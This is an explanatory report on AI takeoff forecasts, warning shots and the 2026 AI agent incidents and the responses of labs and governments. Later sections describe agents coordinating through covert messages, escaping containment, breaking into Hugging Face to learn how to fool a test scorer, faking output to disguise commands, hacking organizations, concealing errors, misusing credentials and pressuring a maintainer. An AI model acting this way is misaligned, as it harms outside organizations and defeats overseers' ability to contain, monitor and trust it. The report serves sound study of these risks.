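The jump that worries Yudkowsky most would come from AI doing AI research. This could happen without any sudden change in the process itself, because slightly stronger feedback can turn a limited but useful boost into explosive growth. If one unit of AI progress speeds up research enough to produce another 0.9 units, which produce another 0.81, and so on, the effect fades and the total approaches 10 units. If each unit produces 1.1 more instead, every round is larger than the last, and growth continues until something such as a shortage of chips stops it.

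The evidence that this feedback exists became much stronger in late 2026. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators with access to the company's internal data estimated that it was making progress about twice as fast as before. They would not have been surprised by a speedup of anywhere from 1.3 to three times, and they guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

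A small METR experiment gives similar evidence. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours of working time to make a training script run faster. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But one programming task leaves out much of research, including the choice of what to work on.

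The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its predictions much earlier after the Anthropic assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down by a substantial amount. This means roughly that a company would choose to have only AI researchers rather than a team of the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even the forecaster with the shortest timeline gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

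Their model failed an important test. They infer from METR's figures that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026, but even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance. Either progress accelerated more than they thought plausible or METR's estimate is too high. Several simpler extrapolations also give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but they aren't independent confirmation because some use the same estimate or Anthropic's own reports.

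In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) is much more confident than before that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating. More research labour has already sped up progress without a matching acceleration in computing power, which counts against the strictest theories of bottlenecks. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still limit progress later. Even if progress does not keep accelerating, Davidson expects full automation to make it two to three times faster, and doubts that society could handle that.

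Ege Erdil, another researcher, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median estimate for full automation was 2040. The evidence from Google DeepMind is mixed. In October the company reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, but in an interview published on 29 November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

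The forecasts are very far apart, but a funder can't safely ignore either. Even the sceptical side gives a one-in-five chance of an explosion within about two years, which is large by the standards of any other disaster. But if 2040 is closer to the truth, a funder who treated 2027 as a deadline would have little money left for the decade in which much of the damage might occur.

### What would settle the dispute, and when

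Christiano's economic test is clear but slow. Nobody could confirm a four-year doubling of the world economy until it had happened, and by then the most dangerous systems might already exist. A one-year doubling without an earlier four-year one would prove Christiano wrong, but even later.

Predictions about specific abilities would give an answer sooner. Testers could measure the separate skills that an attack requires, publish a forecast of when a model will be able to carry out the whole attack, and check the forecast against each new model. If the forecasts were right for several generations of models, across different kinds of attack, they would strongly support the smooth view. If the skills stayed on trend but a model managed the whole attack years early, regulators would know they couldn't rely on the trend. Even a long run of correct forecasts would leave some doubt, because the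 next model might differ from the earlier ones in a way that matters.

The most useful evidence about an intelligence explosion would be whether AI progress keeps accelerating when computing power does not. METR could repeat its fixed-task experiment with every major model, and companies could publish comparable figures on their own research. Naam wants companies to publish these figures and singles out Anthropic for its redactions.

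Whether this evidence would come in time depends on which forecast is right. Under Erdil's median forecast, governments would have years to collect it and respond, but under the AI Futures Project's, the clearest evidence would appear during 2027, perhaps only months before AI could outperform the best human researchers. A legislature that usually takes two years to pass a law would therefore have to start before it knew which forecast was right. Cotton-Barratt and Ord similarly suggest that early safety research should concentrate on fast scenarios, because slow ones will attract more work later.

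If governments halted AI development to gain time, a badly designed halt could cause a sudden jump in capabilities. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* warns of a "compute overhang", a stock of computing power that developers have not yet used. If a government banned large training runs while factories kept making chips, developers could train a far larger model as soon as the ban ended. This would be especially dangerous if they had planned to use each generation of AI to check the next, because that works best when the generations are close in ability. Restricting chip production as well would reduce the problem, although researchers could still discover better training methods during the halt.

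## Whether warning shots come and lead to action

Many people hope that AI will cause a frightening but survivable accident before an irreversible one, and that governments will then take the danger seriously. If they are right, societies could learn about catastrophic risk from experience, and funders would have less reason to pay for prevention in advance.

Four things have to happen for a warning shot to come and lead to adequate action: an event short of catastrophe exposes the larger danger, it comes early enough to leave time for a response, people who can act recognize it as a warning, and their response fits the danger. If each had an 80% chance, given that any earlier ones had happened, the chance of all four would be about 41%.

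### Why a useful warning might come

The treacherous turn assumes that a hostile system can safely wait. *Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay from early 2026, points out that developers now frequently retrain and replace their models. A model that expected to lose its goals in the next round of training might try to seize power too early and fail in public. Its abilities might also be uneven, so a model that excels at hacking could misjudge its ability in some other skill that a takeover requires. A model that was confident its successors would share its goals could still wait. The essay calls the chance of a high-profile warning "non-trivial" rather than high, but readers later commented that it had described the kind of event that happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

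The argument that a warning would come in time assumes the slow takeoff that Christiano predicts. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that a slow takeoff would leave time to test AIs slightly below human level and to get governments involved.

Governments may not need an accident to recognise the danger. In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, Matthew Barnett (2023; not the Barnett of MIRI's governance team) criticises stories in which humanity is "asleep at the wheel". In 2023, when AI had done relatively little harm, President Biden issued an executive order on AI safety, Britain held an international summit, and leading scientists signed a statement about the risk of extinction. Matthew Barnett expected rules to become stricter as AI became visibly more capable, and gave a 60–90% chance that by 2035 the US would require sensible tests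 for deception in the most powerful models. But early action can be reversed, as when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

*Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, a 2022 post, makes the boldest prediction about the last step: a disaster that people could clearly blame on an AI laboratory would nearly shut down AI research. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant did not conclusively kill anyone, yet the regulation that followed made new US plants uneconomic. COVID-19 killed millions and changed much less, which the post attributes to the lack of a culprit that voters could punish, as they could punish Google or Facebook. The post predicts a response like the one to the 11 September 2001 attacks, with much waste and misdirected force but also lasting new institutions.

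The same post says such a disaster is unlikely to come first, because an AI capable of killing millions could probably kill everyone. So even this post, which argues for the fourth step, gives a reason to doubt the first. One reader replied that small disasters from weaker AIs were more likely, but might not produce the same reaction.

A warning shot could also lead to action without governments. In comments on *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (Soares, 2022), the AI safety researchers Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger said their hopes were mainly about AI companies. Shah thought a warning shot could help people who work on safety get companies to adopt particular techniques, which wouldn't require a new law. *Preparing for a warning shot* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that much stronger action may be warranted once there is stronger evidence of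 "imminent, concrete danger".

### Eight criteria and an AI-assisted pandemic

A 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, supporting MIRI's call for a halt, divides the hope more finely, into eight criteria. It applies the first seven to several possible events, including a pandemic that someone starts with AI's help.

| Criterion | What it requires | An AI-assisted pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event could plausibly happen | Plausible, since AI already enables more people to do dangerous work on pathogens |
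| Timely | It happens while prevention is still possible | Doubtful, since the outbreak could overwhelm governments without slowing AI development much |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Yes |
| Sudden | People experience it as a single moment | Yes |
| Unexpected | It goes well beyond what people thought plausible | Yes |
| Attributed to AI | People believe AI was involved, whether or not it was | Doubtful |
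| Causes backlash | People turn against further AI development | Doubtful |
| Response available | Someone has a workable policy ready and can argue for it | Not assessed, because it depends little on the event |

A pandemic best meets the most obvious criteria for a warning shot, but attributing it to AI would be much harder. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and nobody has settled the geographic origin of the 1918 flu. Even if investigators traced a virus to one person's laboratory, they would still have to show that AI had made a real difference to that person's work, and the virus itself might contain no evidence of this.

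The AI company's records might help, but only if it still had them and was willing to hand them over. A company may delete conversations that its software hasn't flagged as dangerous, and software that failed to block a conversation may also have failed to flag it. A careful attacker could also spread the work over several accounts or use a downloaded model that no company monitors.

The response might also be to build more AI. Doctors would probably use AI to develop vaccines, and companies would present it as part of the cure. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine AI laboratories saying that the real risk was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build a better AI for pandemic defence.

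The backlash criterion makes the framework most useful to people who already want a halt. Suppose a pandemic led every country to screen orders for synthetic DNA, but AI development continued as before. MIRI would probably consider the warning wasted, while Narayanan and Kapoor, who favour resilience, could call it a success. Some of the essay's pessimism therefore comes from how it defines a fitting response, and would remain even if the public understood exactly what had happened.

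Two commenters on Soares's post estimated probabilities for a similar chain of steps. Thomas Larsen gave less than a 10% chance of a warning shot, an 80% chance that it would lead to more safety research and caution, and a 70% chance that this would be enough, for an overall chance of less than 6%. Eli Lifland, who later helped write the AI Futures Project's forecasts, put the chance of a warning shot much higher, at 75%, partly because he counted events that frighten people for the wrong reasons. But he gave only a 50% chance that the AI safety community would have a good plan, a 35% chance that it would have the influence to get the plan carried out, and a 5% chance that the plan would turn a doomed future into a good one, for an overall chance of 0.66%.

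Both sets of numbers were quick guesses from October 2022, so the totals mean little. Larsen and Lifland both thought warning shots were of limited use, but Larsen mainly doubted that one would happen, while Lifland mainly doubted that it would save us.

Several warnings could improve the odds. If each independently had the 41% chance in the earlier example, three would give about a 79% chance that at least one worked. But they would probably not be independent, because people who have ignored one warning may find the next easier to ignore.

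### Plenty of data or a single moment

Gradual and sudden harms tend to fail different criteria for a warning shot. A gradual harm can produce a lot of data but may never become the main story in the news. Suppose a regulator has records of 10,000 people whose delusions grew worse as they talked to chatbots. It can compare models, test a remedy and check whether the number of cases falls. But the public may be used to such stories by the time the evidence is convincing.

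The LessWrong essay gives the example of armed robots. Small drones have hunted people in Ukraine since 2024, and in April 2026 Ukrainian forces captured a position using only unmanned machines. Both would have seemed astonishing ten years earlier, but each was a small step from what came before, and newspapers covered the robot assaults as defence-industry news.

People pay attention to a sudden event before anyone knows much about it. If an AI agent blacked out a city, people would immediately demand action, but investigators would have only one case to study. They might not be able to tell whether to blame the model, the company that deployed it or the grid operator. Legislators would have to choose a remedy without knowing whether it would have prevented the blackout.

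The attention an event attracts may also depend little on how much it reveals. In 2015 a cyberattack on Ukrainian electricity companies cut power to about 230,000 people for a few hours. The attack was technically sophisticated, but few people outside the security world remember it. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company, but not the pipeline's controls. The company shut the pipeline as a precaution, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House became involved. The LessWrong essay concludes that disruption to daily life impresses people more than technical skill does.

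A gradual harm can still draw sudden attention if people learn about it all at once. The ozone layer over Antarctica had been thinning for years before scientists reported the "hole" in 1985, with measurements to support the finding. A health agency could try something similar with chatbots by deciding in advance what level of harm would justify an emergency announcement. The announcement would then draw attention to the harm and have data behind it, though the agency couldn't be sure that anyone would listen.

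### What earlier disasters led to

The Option Space, a newsletter that covers AI governance, compared several past disasters and asked mainly whether they had led to international agreements.

A reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down on 28 March 1979. It released very little radiation, but about 140,000 people left the area. A film about a similar accident, *The China Syndrome*, had opened 12 days earlier. The US reformed its nuclear regulator, the industry created its own inspection body, and the government approved no new commercial reactors until 2012. Other countries studied the accident but did not negotiate a treaty, since it had done no harm outside the US and had exposed problems that Americans could fix themselves. The US certainly acted, but its response may not have fitted the danger, since an accident that injured almost nobody helped to hold back nuclear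 power, a source of low-carbon electricity, for decades.

When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, radioactive fallout spread across much of Europe. The Soviet Union admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation. Within five months, countries negotiated two binding conventions, one on warning each other about nuclear accidents and one on helping after them. They could move this quickly because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already had nuclear experts and treaty drafters, and the Soviet Union was already a member. Nuclear operators also founded a worldwide association, modelled on the inspection body that the American industry had set up after the Three Mile Island accident.

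The ozone hole led to a treaty without a disaster. Scientists had warned in 1974 that CFCs, chemicals common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, and the chemical industry had lobbied against regulation for a decade. Two years after scientists reported the hole, countries agreed to the Montreal Protocol, which has since phased out about 98% of ozone-depleting substances. The UN's environment agency had already laid the groundwork for negotiations, and the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable alternatives and come to support regulation.

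COVID-19 did far more harm but led to much less prevention. According to the LessWrong essay, it caused 15 to 35 million extra deaths, yet governments have still done surprisingly little to stockpile protective equipment, monitor wastewater or clean indoor air. World Health Organization members agreed on a binding pandemic treaty in 2025, but it took more than three years to negotiate, the US is not taking part, and nobody can directly enforce it.

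Yudkowsky and Soares find it especially discouraging that governments haven't banned gain-of-function research, which can make viruses deadlier or more infectious. Some experts think COVID-19 may have come from a laboratory. Few scientists do the most dangerous work, so a ban would disrupt little, yet in August 2025 the research continued largely unrestricted around the world. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that if governments won't ban something so risky and so easy to give up, they may not restrain a technology worth trillions of dollars. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo partly agreed in a comment on Soares's post, but pointed out that COVID-19 is only one example and that governments can fail at an easy task and succeed at a harder one. Another commenter suggested the slow spread of nuclear weapons as an example of a harder success, since many governments had strong reasons to want them.

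From these cases, The Option Space draws five conditions that make an agreement more likely:

- a trusted institution with the necessary expertise already exists
- the cause is clear
- the harm crosses borders
- governments' interests are aligned
- a workable solution is ready

AI currently falls short on most of these conditions. There is no equivalent of the IAEA for AI, the cause of an accident may be hard to establish, and the US and China are rivals. Even so, an event can have some effect without meeting every condition. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 harmed hardly anyone, but it alarmed enough politicians for several countries to create AI safety institutes. The international summit that followed at Bletchley Park produced only a non-binding declaration.

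Four cases are too few to establish five conditions. The two events that led quickly to treaties have many other things in common, including that both happened in the mid-1980s, as the Cold War was easing. The Option Space chose well-documented cases that often come up in debates about AI, so it leaves out forgotten accidents. It also notes that countries agreed to some treaties, such as the one on Antarctica, without a disaster. It calls its conclusions a rough map, which is about right.

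The list may also be missing some conditions. The Fukushima accident of 2011 received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding plan, possibly because the 1986 conventions had already filled the most obvious gaps. Another missing condition could be that nobody badly wants the thing being banned. A commenter on Soares's post recalled the researcher Anders Sandberg reaching this conclusion about chemical weapons, CFCs and human cloning. Many companies and governments want advanced AI, so the Montreal Protocol, which phased out CFCs, may be a poor guide to how they would respond.

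The evidence for the value of preparation is stronger than the evidence for the exact list. Negotiators moved quickly in 1986 and 1987 after others had spent years building institutions and finding solutions. The cases can't prove that this preparation made the difference, but drafting a treaty or training inspectors is cheap compared with the disasters it might help prevent.

### How near misses reassure people

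Even if a revealing event happens in time, people may take comfort from it. Gwern argues in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* that a warning shot is a conclusion people draw from an event rather than something they can observe. When Bing Chat threatened its users in 2023, people read the same conversations and interpreted them differently. Some saw an early sign of hostile AI, while others saw a bug that Microsoft could easily patch, or a joke.

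Gwern says that a warning shot is bound to look unimpressive, because people would call it a disaster if it did serious harm. We find it funny when a small child coldly threatens to kill an adult because we know that nearly all children grow up to be decent people, but we have no such assurance about AI. So a person who promises to worry about AI after a warning shot may only be saying that they will worry once something convinces them.

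*Preparing for a warning shot* recommends making predictions and commitments before an event, while nobody yet has a reason to explain it away. For example, a company could promise to suspend any model that tried to copy itself to an outside computer, however clumsy the attempt. Whether the model had tried would be a question of fact. But the next alarming event may be one that nobody thought to include in such a commitment.

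Psychologists have found that people tend to draw comfort from near misses. In one experiment in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students, NASA staff and NASA contractors rated a manager whose decisions had led to a successful space mission, a failure, or a near miss in which only luck prevented failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and much lower after a failure. In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who didn't. The danger felt smaller to them, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the odds of failure.

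Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) reports a later study in which both professional risk experts and members of the public made this mistake, taking fewer precautions against floods and hurricanes after a near miss.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found, though, that people took more risks if they saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen, but more precautions if they saw it as one that almost happened. Suppose an AI agent gets past four of the five barriers around it. The company could truthfully announce that its safeguards had worked, even if an outside investigator reported that only one barrier had stood between the agent and the internet. If the experiments are a good guide, legislators who read only the company's version might become less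 cautious than if they had never heard of the incident.

Feeling safer is sometimes reasonable. The incident is some evidence that the fifth barrier's design works if it was designed to stop exactly this kind of agent, but not if an unrelated power cut stopped the agent. Telling these cases apart requires a proper investigation, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt AI companies could carry out. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA traced the probable cause to particular wires and a leaking coolant line, and redesigned the spacecraft. When an AI model misbehaves, its developers usually retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly why it happened.

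The experiments mostly tested individuals, and a parliament with expert advisers might do better. Writing for PreventionWeb, a disaster-prevention website, the researchers describe decisions about hurricanes as highly nuanced. They also mention an earlier study of people in South Carolina, which found that evacuating unnecessarily for Hurricane Bertha had only a minor effect on whether they left for the next hurricane, Fran. This result is mildly reassuring for people who raise alarms about AI, who often worry that they will lose their audience after a false alarm.

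Public disagreement could make a shared interpretation even harder to reach. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* raises the concern that political groups now get such different news that they no longer share a basic understanding of events. After an AI accident, they might disagree about what had happened before even discussing what to do.

### Whether a disaster would stop a race

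Developers could fully understand a warning and still choose to continue. Tan (2026) argues this mathematically in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In the model, two rivals, such as the US and China, race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any mental task a human can. Whoever deploys first incurs a cost *I*. With probability *p*, the AI is safe and the winner gets a prize worth *V*. Otherwise, a catastrophe occurs and each side loses *D*.

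In the simplest version, in which the loser gets no share of the prize, the expected results for one side are:

Deploy first: *p* × *V* − (1 − *p*) × *D* − *I*

Let the rival deploy: −(1 − *p*) × *D*

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other. Deploying first is better whenever *p* × *V* is greater than *I*, however bad the catastrophe would be. Suppose the prize is worth 20, deployment costs 8 and the chance of success is 80%.

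| Cost of catastrophe to each side | Deploy first | Let the rival deploy | Advantage of deploying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −12 | −20 | 8 |
| 1,000 | −192 | −200 | 8 |

Both sides expect to lose by deploying, and both would do better if neither deployed. Yet even if a warning shot convinced them that a catastrophe would be ten times worse than they had thought, both would still deploy.

A warning shot could speed up the race. Suppose each side thinks it has an 80% chance of deploying safely but its rival has only a 70% chance. Each side then sees letting its rival go first as more dangerous than going first, and the difference grows with the size of the catastrophe. If the loss from a catastrophe rises from 100 to 1,000, the advantage of deploying rises from 18 to 108. Laboratories that think they are safer than their rivals could therefore respond to a disaster by hurrying.

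The result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway. In a nuclear standoff, if one country holds back, its enemy may hold back too, and everybody survives. If there is some chance that restraint in the AI race would also be mutual, with neither side deploying and neither losing anything, the result changes. For a catastrophe with a loss of 100, holding back is better once that chance exceeds 40%. For a loss of 1,000, a chance of just over 4% is enough. When restraint might be mutual, a warning shot that makes catastrophe look worse is therefore a powerful reason to hold back. Tan describes a model from the research organization RAND in which cooperation can also be stable if the expected loss from a catastrophe is greater than the advantage of going first. Tan replies that this model applies to the decision before a race has begun, whereas this race is already under way.

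A warning shot could also change people's estimate of *p*, the chance of success. If an accident lowered both sides' estimate from 80% to 30%, the expected prize would fall from 16 to 6, less than the cost of deploying, and holding back would be better even in Tan's model. An accident showing that developers can't control their systems may therefore do more to slow a race than one showing how much damage AI can do.

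The other assumptions are also questionable. There may be more than two competitors, one country may be more exposed to a catastrophe than another, and the second to deploy may do quite well. If the two sides had agreed to share the prize equally, neither would gain by going first.

Tan accepts that a warning shot could work if it were severe enough to make governments change the payoffs, either by signing a treaty to share the benefits or by requiring a large deposit that developers would lose if they deployed AGI without a safety certificate. Reliable inspection would help too, because a country that knew its rival was years from deploying could take its time. But if inspectors reported that the rival was nearly ready, the country that was behind might rush to deploy whatever it had.

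## What followed the AI agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Other laboratories then disclosed that their models had hacked outside organizations or gone well beyond their instructions. Nobody is known to have died. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", and the months that followed are the best evidence so far on whether such warnings lead to action.

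### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with reduced safeguards. Each agent was supposed to work alone and offline. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in earlier training runs had been leaving each other messages on a shared internal server since 12 May, and one had reached the internet on 26 May. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the server. The security team rebuilt it, incidentally deleting the messages, and testing resumed. The leaders handling the crash had not realized that agents were communicating.

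By 8 July the agents were exchanging messages again, and within days they were running their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, but didn't know whose it was. OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual activity on 19 July, and two days later the company said publicly that its models were responsible.

METR investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, and published the findings in late August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. The agents had found a way to work out the answers to their test within four hours, but thought the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. Their most common reason for attacking Hugging Face was to learn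 how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. The first news reports had wrongly said that they wanted to steal the answers. OpenAI's scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

Some agents refused to take part. One agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on a real company's systems, then carried on when another agent posted "GO". In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents faked output while practising how to disguise the commands they ran.

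The direct damage was limited. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), and OpenAI said its own customers' data was unaffected. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences.

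METR and Redwood studied only the week of 7–13 July. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded how well the safeguards worked and how far the agents had got into the two companies' systems. Outsiders therefore know a good deal about what the agents did that week, but rely on OpenAI for most other information.

### What the other laboratories disclosed

On 30 July Anthropic said its models had hacked three organizations during security tests. It discovered this by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. On 16 September OpenAI reported six more incidents, in which unreleased models had concealed errors, misused credentials or moved files online (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*). On 25 September OpenAI said its agents had also used several US government websites in unexpected ways.

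The public often learned of an incident months after it happened. The dates below come from Ortutay's *A timeline of developments in AI safety since the attack on Hugging Face*, written for the Associated Press (AP), and Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026).

| What happened | When | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini hacked three companies in a test | May | 18 September |
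| An Anthropic model filed 20 incomplete US visa applications | May and August | October |
| An OpenAI agent got into an Australian health statistics portal | 18 June | 24 September |
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | July | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) |
| An Anthropic model sent a false tip to Philadelphia police | July | October |

Google confirmed its case only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the portal breach, and the Philadelphia police made a similar complaint about Anthropic.

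These delays made the autumn look worse than the summer. News reports of misbehaviour increased sharply in September and October, although much of that misbehaviour had happened between May and July. The increase came partly because companies had started searching their records.

Nobody has a reliable count of incidents. California says OpenAI admitted to state investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases. The lawyer James Dempsey, in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, cites an account of tens of thousands of incidents across the leading laboratories. The totals depend on what counts as an incident, so they can't yet show whether the problem is growing.

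In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity test with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported no harm. According to a headline listed by Constellation Research, the institute found 19 attempted attacks by Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

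*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how the institute replayed the scenario. The model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person, although when asked separately it often said such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to tell how much their behaviour had really improved.

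### What the companies changed

OpenAI moved a large amount of computing power to safety within a month, which few laws could have done. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says the company had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. The company also moved staff to security and alignment, and began using AI to monitor its most capable models whenever they use tools in training or testing. This monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers.

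On 20 September, after the first round of fixes, another research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the company's kill switch had failed. OpenAI has since cut frontier training off from the live internet, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* says a central system can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

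On 28 September the company also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, but GPT-6.2 Astra was available by November.

According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said its safeguards made a pause like OpenAI's in August unnecessary. In October, however, it gave six staff from METR, an outside organization, access similar to an employee's and the right to publish reports, which Anthropic can redact only narrowly. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded assessors", including METR. They can also publish independently, but OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for delays.

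The companies made these changes voluntarily and can reverse them. In *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI*, Csernatoni (2026) worries about "performative restraint" and points out that outsiders can investigate only as far as the laboratories share their data. The pauses were more than a performance, since OpenAI gave up weeks of work on its most valuable models. But a company losing ground to rivals will find the next pause harder, and OpenAI seems to accept this. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (1 December 2026), it wants all laboratories to show that their safeguards work before they pass agreed limits, but it has not said exactly where the first limit should be.

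### Governments, courts and diplomacy

The White House announced a Super Intelligence Force in early October. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the process. In mid-October the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA jointly published voluntary practices for handling agents that break through their operators' controls. The agencies ask companies to keep tamper-resistant logs, look for root causes and report near misses.

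Congress has produced bills but no law. On 22 July, the day after OpenAI admitted its role, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran announced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require large AI companies to report safety incidents and be able to shut their systems down, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three broader proposals that were before Congress on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would also put government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until the middle of 2028.

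Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 3 August asking it to preserve its records, and Alabama issued a subpoena on 20 August. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports the state's view that the Hugging Face hack was "entirely foreseeable". Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major laboratory has identified.

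California is asking a court to order changes in OpenAI's practices. It is also seeking any profits from the alleged violations and $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a judge counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. A different way of counting could produce a much larger figure, but the order to change practices probably matters more.

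At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI by then, alleging that ChatGPT harms children, gives dangerous medical advice and encourages paranoia. So more states had sued over harms that build up across many users than over the most dramatic AI incident of the year. This is some evidence that officials don't respond only to sudden events, although the victims of the gradual harms are much easier for a jury to sympathise with.

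International talks have produced little agreement. After a summit in September, the US announced a dialogue with China and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said both sides saw a need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, which would include disclosure of incidents and independent checks. Britain will pursue it during its 2027 presidency of the G20. The incidents have not yet led any government to accept a binding international limit on AI.

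### Loss of control or ordinary negligence

People drew very different lessons from the same events. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, considers the break-in a major warning about loss of control. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra says the break-in felt "more than 50% of the way" from the cheating that researchers had known about six months earlier to a full AI takeover. That cheating typically involved one agent altering a test. In the break-in, over a thousand agents cooperated for days, and some ended their own runs early to gather information for the others.

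Cotra fears that future agents will hide inside an AI company, keep running without permission, and recruit the more capable models that come after them. Cotra expects agents to be capable of setting up such an operation by about the end of February 2027, a much weaker claim than predicting a takeover by then. If agents hide better next time, there may be no warning as clear as this one.

In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, the law professor Klonick (2026) argues that OpenAI cut corners by switching off its safeguards and building a faulty enclosure, then described the failure in a way that advertised its product. Klonick borrows the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts the industry's grandest claims about itself. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins similarly told Straight Arrow that OpenAI's announcement was mainly publicity and only secondarily an admission of fault. AP also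 cites critics of the industry who blame many of the hacks on poor security.

OpenAI's own figures support much of Klonick's argument. When the company repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack its infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases. It also found that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI already had monitoring of this kind in July but wasn't using it on these tests.

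Klonick wrote on 29 July, however, four weeks before the detailed reports, which describe agents that combined several previously unknown software flaws. "Someone left the door open" is therefore too simple an explanation. The September escape also fits this reading poorly, because by then OpenAI was trying hard to keep its models contained. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that when the company later set its strongest models to attack the rebuilt training environment, they found new routes to the internet.

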